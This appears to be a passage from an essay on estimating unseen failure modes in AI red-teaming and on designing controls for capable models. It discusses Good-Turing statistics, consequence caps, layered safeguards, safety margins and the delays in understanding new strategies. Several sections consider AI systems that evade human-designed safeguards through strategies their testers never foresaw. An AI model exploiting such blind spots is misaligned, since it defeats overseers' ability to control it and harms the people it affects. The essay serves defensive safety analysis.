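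Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the idea to software testing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. Ecologists use similar statistics to estimate how many species they have yet to find in a forest, so Böhme treated each input as a captured animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species. He ran a fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate, even though the fuzzer did not sample at random but built new inputs from earlier ones that had uncovered something. If the fuzzer finds no errors, the method still gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018).

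The result depends heavily on what counts as a kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped samples by how many words they shared. Under a strict grouping rule, nearly every sample was its own kind, and the estimated chance of seeing a new kind stayed near 100 percent. A red team that filed everything under "misuse" would estimate that chance at zero. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which uses Good-Turing to estimate how well tests cover the situations a system will meet in use, treats the choice of categories as a key step.

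Testers may stop as soon as their estimate of the chance of an unseen failure looks low enough, which would make the estimate too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit on that chance that remains valid whenever they stop, even if one session reveals several failures. In the paper's trials, the limit held more than 95 percent of the time.

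### When the adversary is not like the testers

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next finding comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Böhme's version covers only what remains undiscovered "within the fuzzer's search space", and a different fuzzer might reach errors that the first would never find. A red team's findings come from people and reflect their habits and training, while a future AI system would choose its strategies differently.

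Suppose human testers come across a certain trick once in 10,000 findings. The chance that they miss it in 200 findings is

0.9999^200 ≈ 0.98

so it will probably not be on their list, and the estimate will stay near 6 percent. If an AI system uses the trick half the time, at least half of its strategies will be of a kind the testers have never seen. If the trick would never occur to a person, no number of human findings will reveal it. The share of the system's strategies that are missing from the list could be anything from zero to 100 percent, and the testers' data cannot narrow that down.

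Even two versions of one program can differ considerably in strategy, as AlphaGo's did in how often they played the early 3-3 invasion. Listing known strategies may also change which ones an adversary uses, because once engineers have blocked those on the list, an AI system that keeps trying can succeed only with unlisted ones.

A high estimate is therefore more informative than a low one. A red team that keeps finding new kinds of attack clearly has an incomplete list, but one that stops finding them may only have run out of ideas.

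### Limits that hold for any strategy

Suppose a company lets an AI agent order office supplies with a payment card that has a limit of $500 a month. The agent can't spend more than that with the card, whatever scheme it forms and whoever tricks it. The company only has to list the things the agent can affect, which is usually easier than listing everything it might do with them.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar approach for biological weapons, in which some safeguards apply to the outside world instead of the model. If suppliers control the sale of certain laboratory chemicals, they hinder every plan that needs those chemicals, including plans no expert has imagined. These controls are one layer of defence in depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that if one fails, others still work. Bengio and colleagues compare this to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which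 are all imperfect but together greatly reduce infections.

The benefit depends on the layers failing independently. If each of three layers fails against one attempt in ten, and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together with probability

0.1^3 = 0.001

Now suppose that one attempt in 20 uses a strategy that none of the designers considered and that gets past all three layers. The chance of failure rises to

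0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

which is about 50 times higher. Layers designed by people with the same threat model are likely to share such gaps. A physical or financial limit is less vulnerable, because its designers did not have to guess the strategy.

The main objection is that an AI system is useful because it can affect things. An agent that can order only $500 of paper clips is safe, but a company will want one that can negotiate contracts. Each time an agent is allowed to do more, it also gains new ways to cause harm. When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available in June 2026, it wrote that "there are new pathways from which harm could arise", although it still rated the risk as low. Some effects are also harder to cap than spending. A model that only answers questions can still influence the people who read the answers, for example by giving them bad advice.

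### Asking AI systems for more ideas

AI systems could also help extend the list. OpenAI and Anthropic already use GPT-Red and Anvil to do this for attacks on their models. Extending a list of plans a model might form on its own is harder, because nobody can test each suggestion and see immediately whether it works.

People would have to sort the good suggestions from the bad. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 pathways to harm, and 50 of them are real. Experts recognise 90 percent of the real ones but also accept 5 percent of the rest. They will keep

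50 × 0.9 = 45 real pathways

9,950 × 0.05 ≈ 498 false ones

so only about one in 12 of the pathways they keep will be real. The five real ones they reject may well be the strangest, since people tend to dismiss dangers that look unfamiliar. Longer lists help most when a suggestion is cheap to test or when one defence covers many suggestions.

An AI adviser might also share a blind spot with the system it helps assess, as copies of KataGo do. Using several models from different developers reduces this problem but may not remove it. Bengio and colleagues note that even separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways.

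### Margins that grow with the gap

The EU code requires companies to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, much as engineers build a bridge to carry more than the heaviest load they expect. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after testing, for safeguards that might fail, and for errors in the assessment itself, taking into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company that has recently discovered a serious mistake in an old assessment therefore has a reason to widen its margin.

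There is also a good argument for widening the margin as the model pulls ahead of its testers, which the code does not explicitly require. A clean test result means less when the testers are outmatched. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a serious flaw, and ten independent teams look for it and find nothing. If each team would find an existing flaw with probability s, the chance that the model has the flaw anyway is

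(1 - s)^10 / (1 + (1 - s)^10)

For s, we can borrow the forecasts of human success that Panfilov and colleagues' formula gives for models with different exam scores. The forecasts are about jailbreaks, so the results are only an illustration:

| Model's exam score | Chance that one team finds the flaw | Chance of a flaw after ten clean searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.898 | 31% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 24% |
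| 0.99 | 0.7% | 48% |

Ten searches that find nothing provide almost no evidence that the last model is safe, though they are reassuring about the first. The possible damage also grows from the first model to the last. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview appeared to be both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more harm if it fails.

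Deciding how wide the margin should be is much harder. Bridge engineers can measure loads in tonnes, but the gap between a model and its testers has no agreed unit. Even rough measures can stop working. The blog rud.is notes that Anthropic's best tests of whether models can automate research have saturated, meaning scores are near the maximum and no longer show how much more capable one model is than another. Unlike aviation and nuclear regulators, AI companies also rarely set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so they usually have no fixed point from which to measure a margin.

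### Holding a model back

If a company can't trust its list for a very capable model, it can choose not to release the model. Companies that sign the EU code promise to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, and otherwise to restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until its safeguards meet a set standard.

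These rules depend on lists too, because a company must identify a risk before calling it unacceptable. The company could instead use the red team's own record as a trigger. If its experts failed to foresee many of the strategies that one model used, the company would have little reason to trust their list for a stronger model.

Axios reports that Anthropic has no plan to release its Model 2, though it appears to be more powerful than Mythos, and that the company is not slowing development broadly. Anthropic may be withholding the model for reasons other than safety. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* that low adoption of Fable 5 could be one. An unreleased model can still cause harm if staff use it internally, and several of Anthropic's eight pathways begin inside an AI company.

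Competition is the most serious obstacle. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. If a rival then releases an equally capable model, the delay has done little to reduce the risk. GovAI argues that it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. A rule that applied to every developer would make competition less of an obstacle, but someone would still have to decide which models are too capable.

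### How long people need to understand a new strategy

Planners could estimate how long it would take to understand a new strategy. Go professionals took about a year and a half after AlphaGo's match to start playing better openings. That is about 20 times as long as the four weeks (20 business days) that the EU code describes as the minimum appropriate for most model evaluations. The comparison is rough, because evaluators only have to find a danger, while the professionals had to improve their own play. But four weeks would be short for explaining an unfamiliar strategy.

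New models arrive faster than people learned from AlphaGo. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June and Model 2 by mid-July, an average of less than two months apart. If people need six months to understand one model's strategy, the company will have built about three more models by then. Their findings may still apply to the later models, as Kellin Pelrine's understanding of the ring attack did to other Go programs.

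The assessments also lag behind events. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to July 15. Mowshowitz remarked that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. The rules change quickly too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, has a changelog listing five versions between February 24 and July 8, about one every 34 days. Frequent revision lets the company add a new danger soon after discovering it, but the policy will change two or three times during a three-month outside review.

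People also have to notice a strategy before they can start to understand it. Anthropic took only a day to find its three security incidents, but it did not start looking until July, and the earliest incident dated from April. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democrat in the US Congress, complained in a letter that the company had not fully answered whether there were others.

A planner can combine these delays with a limit on consequences. Suppose that each use of an unknown strategy can cost at most b, that the system uses it r times a week, that people need D weeks to notice it, and that they need another U weeks to understand and block it. The total loss is then at most

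b × r × (D + U)

With a limit of $10,000 per use, one use a week, 13 weeks to notice and 26 weeks to understand, this comes to $390,000. If the company can switch the system off as soon as it notices, the loss stops at $130,000, but the company must do without the system for the next 26 weeks. It can make this calculation without knowing the strategy. However, D and U are guesses based on past cases, and a stranger strategy may take longer to notice and understand.

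The calculation is no use for a harm that happens once and can't be undone. The EU code lists harm that spreads faster than defenders can respond, and harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse, among the features that make a risk systemic. If a single use of a strategy could cause that kind of harm, people would have to block the strategy before anyone had seen it, or keep the system away from whatever it could damage.
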